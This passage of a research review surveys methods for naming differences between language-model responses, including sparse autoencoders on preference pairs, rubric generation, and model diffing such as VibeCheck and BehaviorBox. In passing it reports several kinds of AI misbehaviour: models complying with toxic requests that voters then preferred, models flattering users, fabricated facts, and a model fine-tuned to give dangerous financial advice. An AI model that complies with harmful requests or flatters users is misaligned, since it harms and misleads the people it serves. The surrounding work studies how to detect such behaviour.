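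The earlier paper *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to fix repetition in book reviews and code, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises variety. Both findings could be right, since prompting may raise variety without fully restoring it. After preference training, Verbalized Sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's variety on the poem task, compared with a quarter for single answers.

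### Using several models

Different models' answers to the same open-ended requests overlap a good deal. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers.

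Liu and colleagues measured how mixing models affects diversity coverage. The best single model reached 23.8 percent, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models gave the same figure. Choosing the best model for each request with hindsight would have given 33.0 percent, so the models have different strengths. A small classifier trained to predict the best model achieved 26.3 percent, or 26.7 percent when it picked two models.

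In a test on only ten requests, using more than two of the best models did not help. But when the researchers picked models at random, coverage rose from 20.9 percent with one model to 24.3 percent with ten, so mixing may be most useful to someone who doesn't know which model to choose. The best single model, which has a billion parameters, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality of 3.0, so high coverage can also come from many mediocre answers.

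### From jokes to grading criteria

None of these figures measures whether a proposer would find more specific concepts in preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues mention hypothesis generation as a possible use of their method but did not test it. Lack of variety is also a problem in research ideas, which are closer to concepts than jokes are. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that model-written ideas cover a much narrower range of problems and contributions than human ones, even though individual ideas can look novel.

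The closest work on preference data concerns rubrics, lists of criteria for grading responses. Some rubric generators are designed for breadth from the start. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for instance, recommends that rubrics cover accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research the question first and base its criteria on the evidence it finds, which is more specific than the prompt.

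*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from preference pairs with a method also called Auto-Rubric. A model reads one pair and proposes criteria that explain the choice. A judge then applies them to the same pair, and if it picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. On one dataset of human choices, these revisions raised the share of pairs that the criteria explained from 86 to 96 percent.

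The researchers then select a varied subset of criteria by their embeddings. They add one criterion at a time, always the one that most increases the coding rate:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E contains the embeddings of the n selected criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 0.5. The determinant is larger when the embeddings point in more varied directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. "Hidden gems" would therefore add little to the rate if "off-route places" were already in the set.

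With criteria selected this way, Qwen3-32B picked the better response on 82.3 percent of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, compared with 79.1 percent with randomly selected criteria and 75.6 percent with none. Checking each criterion against its pair added only 0.3 points over revision without checks on this benchmark, but 2.3 points on another. Across four benchmarks, the average advantage over Inverse Constitutional AI was 2.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3-14B did a point worse.

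The process stopped after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences, but the formula makes gains shrink even when criteria are unrelated. Adding a 51st criterion to 50 others would raise the coding rate by only 0.0014 if all 51 were unrelated, and selection stops when the gain falls below 0.002. Some criteria did overlap, because the measured gain eventually turned negative, which could not happen with unrelated criteria.

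In the last step, a model organises the criteria into five dimensions, each with a few concrete checks. The table shows how the five performed on new pairs.

| Dimension | Favours one response | Correct when it does | Accuracy lost without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structured presentation | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive and coherent coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 |
| Factual accuracy and context consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 |
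| Strict compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 |
| Narrative and context fidelity | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 |

Although the method starts from individual pairs and penalises repetition, most of these dimensions are as generic as the concepts on Calderon and colleagues' exclusion list. The researchers chose to group 60 criteria under only five headings, which therefore have to be broad. The judge did slightly better with the grouped criteria than with an ungrouped list, by 1.1 points on RewardBench 2. The dimension that applies least often is the most accurate when it does apply, yet removing it reduces accuracy the least.

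## Finding differences with sparse autoencoders before naming them, 2025 to 2026

Exclusion lists and varied sampling change what a proposer suggests, but the search still starts with a language model reading a few responses and picking out what seems notable. Movva and colleagues reversed this order in a method first released in October 2025. A sparse autoencoder first finds numerical differences between responses that recur across a whole dataset, and a language model then describes each one in words. The model's tendency to answer "helpfulness" can still produce a bad name, but it no longer affects which differences the method finds.

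### Subtracting one response from the other

The method starts by subtracting response B's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from response A's. This removes much of what the responses share. Both answers in the Lisbon pair describe a short trip to the city, so the difference should mostly reflect the ferry and warehouses in one and the monastery and tram in the other.

Nobody can read the remainder directly, so the autoencoder rewrites it as 32 numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

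z = largest values of (We + b)

ê = Vz + c

Here e is the difference between the embeddings, z contains the features, and ê is the rebuilt difference. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to bring ê as close to e as possible.

The autoencoder is limited to an average of about four nonzero features per pair. In each training batch of N pairs, it keeps the 4N largest values and sets the rest to zero, so pairs that differ in many ways can use more features than pairs of similar responses. This limit discourages the network from spreading one difference across all 32 features, because the network does best under it when each feature represents a difference that occurs in many pairs.

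Movva and colleagues let features take negative values, which most sparse autoencoders don't allow. A feature for off-route places can then be positive if response A recommends them, negative if response B does, and zero if neither does. When they tried the usual design, it learned two features for one concept, one for each response.

They also trained the autoencoder to rebuild the difference from its first eight features alone, as well as from all 32. This encourages the first eight to capture broad differences and the rest to capture narrower ones.

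### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, the researchers drew five pairs of responses from the top 5 percent of the feature's values and had GPT-5 describe what distinguished the two responses in each pair. Calderon and colleagues had grouped pairs by subject, but these pairs were grouped by how their responses differed. For a feature that tracks lesser-known recommendations, the pairs might cover Lisbon, restaurants in Osaka and a weekend hike, with one response in each suggesting the lesser-known option. When a narrow description fits every example, the model has less need for a vague one like "helpful".

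The prompt also discourages generic names. It says the responses differ along a single axis, requires an objective and concrete attribute, and gives "is helpful" as an example of a name that isn't concrete enough. Some of the specificity may therefore come from the prompt rather than the autoencoder. The researchers did not report a test that separates the two.

They generated five descriptions of each feature from different samples. To test each description, GPT-5-mini read 300 new pairs on which the feature was not zero, and recorded +1 if the description fitted A better, −1 if it fitted B better and 0 if it fitted neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. They kept the description with the highest fidelity, and discarded the feature if that fidelity was not significantly different from zero at the 0.05 level after correcting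 for the number of features tested.

The published lists contain 16 to 31 usable features for each of seven datasets. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the autoencoder with simpler ways to get 32 features. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the uncorrelated directions in which the embeddings vary most. The table shows averages over the seven datasets.

| Source of the 32 features | Average fidelity | Significant features | Significant and distinct features |
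|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| The 32 embedding numbers that vary most | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Nearly every pair has a nonzero score on every principal component, so five pairs with high scores on one component can also differ in many other ways. This probably makes the component hard to name.

Two further checks on one dataset, HH-RLHF, suggest that the features are reasonably stable. The researchers reran the method with a different random seed and then with a different embedding model, and matched each feature to the most similar one in the new run. Some matches are close, such as two descriptions of refusing to give harmful advice. Others are loose. For example, a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act matched one for brief replies without specific information. This procedure matches every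 feature to another, even when the two are not very similar, and the researchers gave examples but no measure of agreement.

### Why more features brought more redundancy

Researchers studying the inside of language models often need sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features, because the features must represent almost anything a text can contain. Two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways, so once the common differences have features, adding more tends to split them into near-copies.

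Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. The share that were both distinct and well described fell from 39 percent with 32 features to 29 percent with 128, and predictions of preferences did not improve. The 39 percent conflicts with their other comparison, where the figure is 18.0 of 32, or 56 percent, and they don't explain the difference. Some redundancy remains even with 32 features, as in the PRISM list, which has separate features for not mentioning being an AI, not identifying as a conversational assistant, and avoiding the phrase "As an AI".

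Using more features can produce more distinct concepts even as the share of features that yield one falls. On the Community Alignment dataset, 32 features gave 24 distinct concepts (75%), and 128 gave 72 (56%). The researchers preferred the shorter list because it is easier to read, but they describe the choice as a judgment call.

The number of features also affects how rare a concept can be. If four of 32 features are active on a typical pair, the average feature is active on 12.5 percent of pairs. The 31 usable features for Community Alignment average about 12.6 percent, so the similar frequencies of many concepts in that dataset partly reflect the autoencoder's settings. With 128 features and four active, the average would fall to about 3 percent.

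A property found in 1 percent of pairs can get its own feature, but only one feature in the published lists is that rare. A set of 32 features is likely to miss such properties. Someone looking for specific concepts might reasonably choose 128 features and merge the duplicates, since merging is easier than recovering a concept that never got a feature.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Without using the preference labels, the autoencoder and the naming step find how the paired responses differ. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the differences that also predict which response people chose.

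PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate how much the choice of responses matters. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction, but the features are quite different. The features in PRISM mostly concern whether and how a response engages with the question, such as whether it gives information about abortion, refuses to express an opinion or mentions being an AI. Those in Community Alignment concern content, such as sustainability, technology, luxury, tradition or less-visited places.

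The researchers attribute this to how the responses in each dataset were generated. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models at high temperature. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was prompted to write four responses together with "diverse values". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, calls this negatively correlated sampling because each response is meant to differ from the others.

 

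The reason for this approach is that models' default responses are too alike. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ordinary sampling at a given temperature limits what a model can learn about people's preferences, and more varied candidate responses make those preferences easier to learn.

The comparison suggests that the way responses are sampled limits which concepts any method can find, though the two datasets also differ in their prompts, models and annotators. The first two steps need no labels, so developers could run them on a sample of responses and check for the differences they care about before paying annotators.

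### Measuring the effect of a feature

The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices. Movva and colleagues fitted one logistic regression per feature, with the difference in word count as a control:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βD + γx), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

D is 1 if the feature is positive, meaning A has more of it, and 0 if it is negative. The regression leaves out pairs on which the feature is zero. The standardised difference in word count is x, and α, β and γ are fitted weights. The change in win rate is the average, over the remaining pairs, of

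σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)

If α is 0.14 and β is −0.28 for off-route places, and the two responses are equally long, A has a 46.5 percent chance of winning when it recommends such places and a 53.5 percent chance when B does. The difference is −7 points, which is the figure the researchers found on Community Alignment. Annotators in that dataset therefore chose the off-route response slightly less than half the time. By the same reasoning, a difference of −34 points means the response with the feature wins about a third of the time.

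Each regression includes only one feature, so two features that describe nearly the same thing can both have large effects. The effects of the listed features therefore can't be added together.

### Broad and specific preferences

Across the datasets, people consistently prefer direct, relevant answers, and they prefer structured formatting to paragraphs. On Community Alignment, answering directly with practical suggestions raises the win rate by 36 points, while writing prose instead of lists lowers it by 48 points. On PRISM, the largest effect is a 44-point gain for an informative answer of several sentences over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment.

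Formatting is a narrow property, but the others are close in meaning to "helpful", though easier for a reader to check. An explanation built with an autoencoder therefore still includes broad concepts alongside narrower ones when responses differ in those broad ways.

Most of the other preferences depend on the dataset. To compare datasets, the researchers chose 12 features general enough to apply to several of them and had GPT-5-mini score 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised the win rate on LMArena but lowered it on PRISM, where it had the largest effect of these features.

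A feature's name needs checking against the response pairs, as the strongest specific preference on Community Alignment shows. Responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, because 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, one user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand.

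The specific concept's effect may therefore come from a generic one, relevance. Several other features fit this reading. Responses that avoided emphasising community, technology or economics did better by 14 to 20 points. A model that has to write four answers with different values may force a theme into some of them, and annotators may object more to the theme being forced than to its content. The autoencoder can't separate these explanations because it takes only the responses as input, not the prompt.

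### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the features with those from the full embeddings and from a reward model. The reward model was a version of Llama 3.2 3B that they trained on the same preferences. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

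| Dataset | Usable features | Features that predict choices | AUC, features | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 25 | 15 | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

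The features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over chance, averaged across the datasets. About two thirds of the remaining gap in AUC came from using a linear model of the embeddings instead of the reward model, and the rest came from reducing the embeddings' 1,536 numbers to 32 features.

The features did almost as well as the reward model on LMArena, but achieved only 30 percent of its improvement on HH-RLHF. Missing information about the prompt may partly explain the difference. When the researchers added terms for how each response relates to its prompt, the AUC of the embeddings on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain across datasets was below 0.01. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers from every dataset, since embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The figures therefore don't apply to mathematics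 or programming.

A small number of features may provide most of the predictive power. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 ICML conference abstract describing a similar method, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal that embeddings can predict on six datasets. This fits the flat results for larger autoencoders. It also makes overall accuracy a poor test of whether a long list of specific concepts is worth having, because most of the concepts would improve accuracy little even if they were real.

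Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, which allowed a check that doesn't depend on prediction. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active on each pair, and 60 percent matched at least one. For example, one annotator liked the idea of a bohemian quarter full of artisanal shops, which matched the feature for off-the-beaten-path recommendations. But four randomly chosen inactive features also matched 33 percent of the time, so the matching was fairly lenient.

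### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model propose rules from individual pairs, on each of five datasets. They counted how many significantly predicted the labels, first in a separate regression for each method and then in a joint regression with all twenty. A concept that duplicates others is less likely to be significant, so a method scores higher when its concepts are distinct as well as predictive.

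| Dataset | Autoencoder, separate | Inverse Constitutional AI, separate | Autoencoder, joint | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

The significant principles tended to be general. One for LMArena was "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", and one for Community Alignment was "directly answers the user's question with specifics". None of the LMArena principles mentioned the preference for headings and lists or for unsafe responses over refusals. The Community Alignment principles omitted the dislike of sustainability and of luxury recommendations, which lowered the win rate by 10 points.

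PKU, a safety dataset, is the exception. The two methods tied in separate regressions, but in the joint regression all eight principles remained significant and only four features did. Three of the PKU features describe giving harmful help in slightly different words, so they probably explain some of the same choices as one another and as the principles. When annotators mostly apply one broad standard, a few broad principles may explain their choices better than several narrow features.

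The 21 principles that stayed significant overall show that broad concepts can carry information the autoencoder misses. Movva and colleagues call the methods complementary. Their counts don't measure the size of the effects, and the paper doesn't report which set of ten gives more accurate predictions.

The method used to choose the ten features slightly favours common ones. It ranks features by the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, and a feature that is usually zero has a small standard deviation. If two features are equally strong and influential when active, but one is active on 16 percent of pairs and the other on 4 percent, the rarer one gets about half the weight. The comparison therefore tests the top-ranked features, and the most specific ones may rank lower.

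### Ratings, relabelling and individual tastes

As a basic "sniff test", Movva and colleagues had three machine learning researchers from outside the study rate 47 leading features that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were clear enough to check for in a new response, and 41 would help someone understand what people prefer. The raters saw only features that had already passed the statistical tests, and they didn't rate principles from Inverse Constitutional AI for comparison.

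A more practical test used the refusal feature on LMArena, where responses that refused a request had a win rate 31 points lower. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), with no significant change on other subjects.

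The same correction changed the LMArena rankings, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 rating points and moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50. The label "helpfulness" could not have guided this correction because it doesn't identify which votes to correct for. A developer who already suspected the problem could have found the refusals with a simple prompt, since they are easy to recognise, but the autoencoder revealed the preference without anyone having to suspect it first.

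Specific features can also show where people disagree. Community Alignment has enough choices per annotator to estimate individual effects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM. Most annotators disliked prose where a list would do, but an estimated 18 percent preferred it. Adjusting only this feature to each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other choices by about 1 percent. The gain is small, but a developer can see exactly what has been personalised and can choose not to personalise features about politics.

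### Five methods applied to judges

Wedgwood and colleagues applied the approach to judges and compared it with four alternatives. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and collected choices from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each method produced 32 features:

- PCA on the differences between embeddings.
- A sparse autoencoder with 32 features, following the design of Movva and colleagues.
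- A larger autoencoder with 128 features, from which a regression selected the 32 that best predicted the judge's choices.
- PCA on the last hidden layer of a neural network trained to predict those choices.
- A sparse autoencoder on the same layer.

The last two methods are supervised, because the judge's choices shape the features themselves. In the table, a feature counts as interpretable if its description passed a significance test, and a range means the number depended on the judge.

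| Method | Interpretable features of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder on differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder with selection | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The autoencoder produced more than four times as many interpretable features as PCA and predicted almost as well, which agrees with the earlier comparison on human data. The supervised methods predicted far better, but at most six of their features had valid descriptions. The prediction scores use all 32 features, including those without a valid description. For at least one judge, supervised PCA achieved an AUC above 0.8 even though none of its features had a valid description.

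Wedgwood and colleagues take the gap in prediction as evidence that judges' choices depend on the embeddings in a nonlinear way. But the neural network also had access to the prompt, unlike the other three methods, so nonlinearity may not be the whole explanation. The researchers held back a fifth of the data at each stage but don't say whether it was the same fifth. If it wasn't, the network had been trained on the correct choices for many of the test pairs, which would inflate its scores.

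The supervised features are hard to name, possibly because the network has to turn its last hidden layer into a single score, so much of that layer may encode how good a response is overall. An accurate name for such a feature would be something like "better" or "more helpful", but the naming prompt, which the researchers took from Movva and colleagues, rules out such names. If this is right, some of the loss in interpretability comes from generic concepts that predict well but that the method cannot name. The researchers did not test this explanation.

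Selecting features for prediction had the same effect, but milder. The larger autoencoder's AUC was at most 0.02 higher than the smaller one's, and its number of interpretable features fell from 18 to between 7 and 17.

The plain autoencoder's 18 features still revealed differences between judges and people. All three judges favoured responses that emphasised concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the reverse. GPT-5.1 and Claude also favoured responses that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests less than people did, by about six points of win rate.

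Results from single domains were more uneven. On Reddit questions about law, GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable than Reddit voters to responses that focused on facts and formal processes instead of lawsuits or surveillance equipment. A researcher would be unlikely to list such a specific concept in advance. On questions about academic life, however, many of the features were stand-ins for length and formality, so limiting the data to one domain didn't always produce specific concepts.

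### Fidelity and specificity

Both studies keep a feature if its description passes a significance test, but a vague description can pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Suppose a feature takes the values +1 and −1 equally often and tracks off-route recommendations. The description "recommends places off the usual tourist route" might identify the right response in 90 percent of the test pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The vaguer "suggests interesting things to do" might identify it in 60 percent, and would still pass with a correlation of 0.2.

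Choosing the best of five descriptions helps if one of them is specific. If all five are vague, the test can't reject them for vagueness, because it includes only pairs on which the feature is active. Adding inactive pairs would expose the problem, because on those pairs the vague description would often still favour one response, while the off-route description would fit neither. Wedgwood and colleagues used an even narrower sample of 100 pairs with large values, where the contrast between the responses is easiest to see.

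A description can also be too narrow, since it comes from five of the strongest examples and the feature may respond to something broader at ordinary values. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to, and recommend reading pairs with a range of values. In their Reddit results, concise, direct advice raised the win rate by 31 points and a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raised it by 29, but detailed responses of several sentences lowered it by 10. These descriptions contradict one another if taken literally, so at least one must leave out something important.

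The regression estimates the effects of the numerical features, but readers see only the written descriptions of them. A description with a fidelity of 0.33, the average in the comparison with PCA, accounts for about a tenth of the variation in its feature. To check directly whether the effects hold for the descriptions, a model can score new pairs using only the descriptions, and the regression can then be fitted again. Movva and colleagues did this for the 12 general features they compared across datasets, but not for the more specific ones.

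## Naming how two models' outputs differ, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can also look for concepts without preference labels, by collecting two models' answers to the same prompts and searching for properties that distinguish the models. Developers can use this to learn how a new version of a model differs from the old one, including in ways that no benchmark tests. Each response is labeled with the name of the model that produced it instead of a judgment of its quality, which makes some generic concepts easier to exclude.

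### What a comparison rules out

As in the propose-and-verify methods of 2022 and 2023, a concept that is equally common on both sides is discarded, however often a proposer names it. In preference data, "more helpful" survives this check because it nearly restates the label. When two models are compared, the label only identifies which model wrote the answer, so "more helpful" is discarded if their answers are equally helpful.

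Adding more models makes the comparison stricter. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared one target model with nine others by calculating

difference = f(target) − max f(other)

where f is the share of a model's responses that have a property. Suppose model A recommends places off the usual tourist route in 60 percent of its travel answers. Its lead over a single model that does so in 10 percent is 50 points, but if one of nine rivals does so in 55 percent, the lead falls to 5. This isolates what is peculiar to one model, but it can hide a trait that just one rival shares. Comparisons also miss faults that all the models have in common. Two models that flatter users equally often will look the same.

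### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses "vibe" for a concept with a low and a high end, such as tone that runs from formal to friendly. It considers a vibe useful if different scorers agree on which response ranks higher, one model's responses consistently rank higher than the other's, and the vibe helps predict which response users prefer.

In each round of the search, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five prompts at a time, and lists the differences it finds. A summarising step keeps the ones that come up most often. Two cheaper language models then compare each pair of responses on every concept, scoring it +1, −1 or 0. Each scorer sees the pair in both orders, and its score is 0 if the order changes its answer.

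Dunlap and colleagues drop a concept if the scorers' agreement is below 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, or if its average score, which they call separability, is below 0.05. They don't filter on the third criterion, because they assume that a prompt asking for useful differences will produce concepts that matter to users.

To find differences the first round missed, they train a classifier to guess from the scores which model wrote which response. GPT-4o then reads the pairs the classifier got wrong and looks for differences not yet on the list. After three to five rounds, new concepts no longer reduced the errors much. Ludan and colleagues had earlier searched prediction errors in a similar way.

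The main test compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena conversations. The baseline was a list of ten common differences between models that GPT-4o wrote in advance. Predictions of which model wrote a response were 72 percent accurate using that list. Using VibeCheck's concepts, they were 69 percent accurate after one round and 80 percent after three. Predictions of users' choices, however, were about 61 percent accurate with either list.

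Some of the discovered concepts are easy to check, such as the use of bold type or personal pronouns. Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models. The list written in advance has broader entries, such as "Engagement" and "Detail and Elaboration". The more specific concepts helped tell the models apart but did not improve predictions of what users liked.

Some of VibeCheck's concepts still overlapped. In another test, Dunlap and colleagues compared its concepts with ten differences that people had found between human and GPT-3.5 answers. VibeCheck recovered most of them, but three of its top ten concepts ("longer", "more thorough" and "more comprehensive") matched the same difference, and it missed GPT-3.5's tendency to make up facts.

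Links between these concepts and preferences are hard to interpret when the data covers only two models, because anything that distinguishes the more popular model will also be associated with winning. Language models supplied the preferences for both a summarisation task and a set of mathematics problems. On summarisation, one model won 71 percent of the comparisons, while predictions from the top five concepts were 61 percent accurate. On mathematics, one model won 76 percent, and the predictions were 73 percent accurate. Always choosing the more popular model would have been more accurate on both tasks, unless the test set was balanced.

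### BehaviorBox and very narrow features

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds differences between two models by giving them the same existing text, without collecting any responses. It records the probability that each model assigns to every word. The model that assigns a word the higher probability predicts that word better in that context.

Tjuatja and Neubig represented each word by a 768-number embedding of the word in its context, plus the two models' probabilities for that word. A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features then found groups of words that appear in similar contexts and on which the models differ in similar ways. They scaled up the two probabilities to make up 70 percent of the input's magnitude, since they could otherwise have no effect on the features. When they scaled the probabilities up too far, some groups had a large gap between the models but no common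 meaning.

For each feature, the researchers took up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly. They kept the feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities was above 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically at least 2.7 times the other's. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether up to 20 of these words, shown in context, formed a coherent group, and to name the group.

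A second prompt had Claude check the name. If the name was accurate but missed a more specific trend, Claude suggested a better one. Most other methods only test whether a description is accurate enough. After this check, the researchers corrected or discarded faulty names by hand.

They ran the method on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. The table gives some of the results. "Chat" and "DPO" mark versions that developers had trained further on preferences.

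| Models compared | Better model | Words it predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Chat | "were" in hypothetical statements, typically after "if you" |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Chat | Exclamation marks after emotional or dramatic statements |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Base | Double commas between entries in parish registers |
| OLMo 2 7B and its DPO version | DPO | Requests to "have a word with" someone |
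| OLMo 2 7B and its DPO version | Base | "genus" in descriptions of one group of ray-finned fish |
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 13B | "wood" as a misspelling of "would" |

These concepts are much narrower than those from preference data, partly because the method groups single words or punctuation marks, and a label like "helpful" or "engaging" can't describe a group of commas.

The narrow features still overlap. Four of the five features on which OLMo 2 7B beat the 13B version describe references to original illustrations in HTML files, and all four have the same measured difference. Of the 29 features on which Llama 2 7B beat OLMo 2 7B, 18 mention tabs. The fish feature may also come from only a few documents.

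A model can predict a word well without writing it often, so the researchers counted the strings for eight features in text that Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B had generated. In 500 samples from each model, six of the eight strings were significantly more frequent in the output of the model that predicted them better. The difference for the seventh was not significant, and the eighth, "morrow", never appeared. In a larger set of 5,000 samples, "morrow" appeared 20 times in Llama's text and never in OLMo's.

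Average scores can hide differences like these. The Llama and OLMo models of the same size had nearly equal perplexity, but comparing them produced more features than any other comparison. The features don't show whether users would care about the differences.

### Sparse autoencoders and direct prompting

Jiang and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with direct prompting on models' actual responses. Their autoencoder has 65,536 features and takes as input the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it processes a text. The method needs only the text of the responses from the models being compared, so it also works for models whose internals are private.

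They counted how often each feature was active in each model's responses and kept the 200 features with the largest differences. For each one, a language model wrote a new description from ten texts that activated the feature and ten that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses about how the models differ, and a language model checked each hypothesis against every response.

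For the prompting methods, Gemini listed the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the researchers then either summarised or clustered the lists into at most ten hypotheses. The table covers two sets of comparisons. In the first, they compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models. In the second, they compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna 7B, the model it was fine-tuned from. A difference counts as valid if the check found a gap of more than one percentage point, and the averages include only valid differences.

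| | Sparse autoencoder | Prompting and summarising | Prompting and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-model comparisons: valid differences | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Ten-model comparisons: average size (points) | 27 | 8 | 15 |
| Ten-model comparisons: tokens used | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna: valid differences | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna: average size (points) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
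| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna: tokens used | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |

The methods found similar numbers of valid differences, but the autoencoder found larger ones with less processing. This advantage was greatest with ten models because the autoencoder processes each response once, while the prompting methods must process responses again for each comparison.

The counts include some near-duplicates. The autoencoder's two largest differences for Grok-4, both about 46 points, were offering further help and asking for more details with phrases like "let me know". Many of the same closing sentences could easily fit both descriptions. Clustering found one difference of the same size, an invitation to continue the conversation.

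Jiang and colleagues observed that the autoencoder captured more specific properties, while prompting focused on higher-level qualities such as flawed reasoning. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They improved both kinds of method, ran them on responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and tested the resulting descriptions on 500 others.

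They replaced the single score that earlier studies had used with two measures. Frequency is the share of response pairs in which a description applies more to one response than the other. Accuracy is how often it then picks the right model. The older kind of score combines them:

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A description that applies to 10 percent of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55 percent of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

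VibeCheck's separability score combines how often a description applies and how often it is right in the same way, so its cut-off can favour vague concepts over rare, precise ones. Kempf and colleagues compared the original Qwen 2.5 7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The prompting method described the fine-tuned version's advice as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This description applied to 3.4 percent of pairs and was right every time, so its combined score is 0.034. VibeCheck would drop it but keep a description that always applied and was right 53 percent of the time.

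Kempf and colleagues measured abstraction by having three language models rate each description from 1 (specific words or punctuation) to 5 (broad behaviour). Descriptions from prompting averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three comparisons, and those from the autoencoder averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. The two methods were about equal overall in accuracy, frequency and ratings of how interesting their descriptions were.

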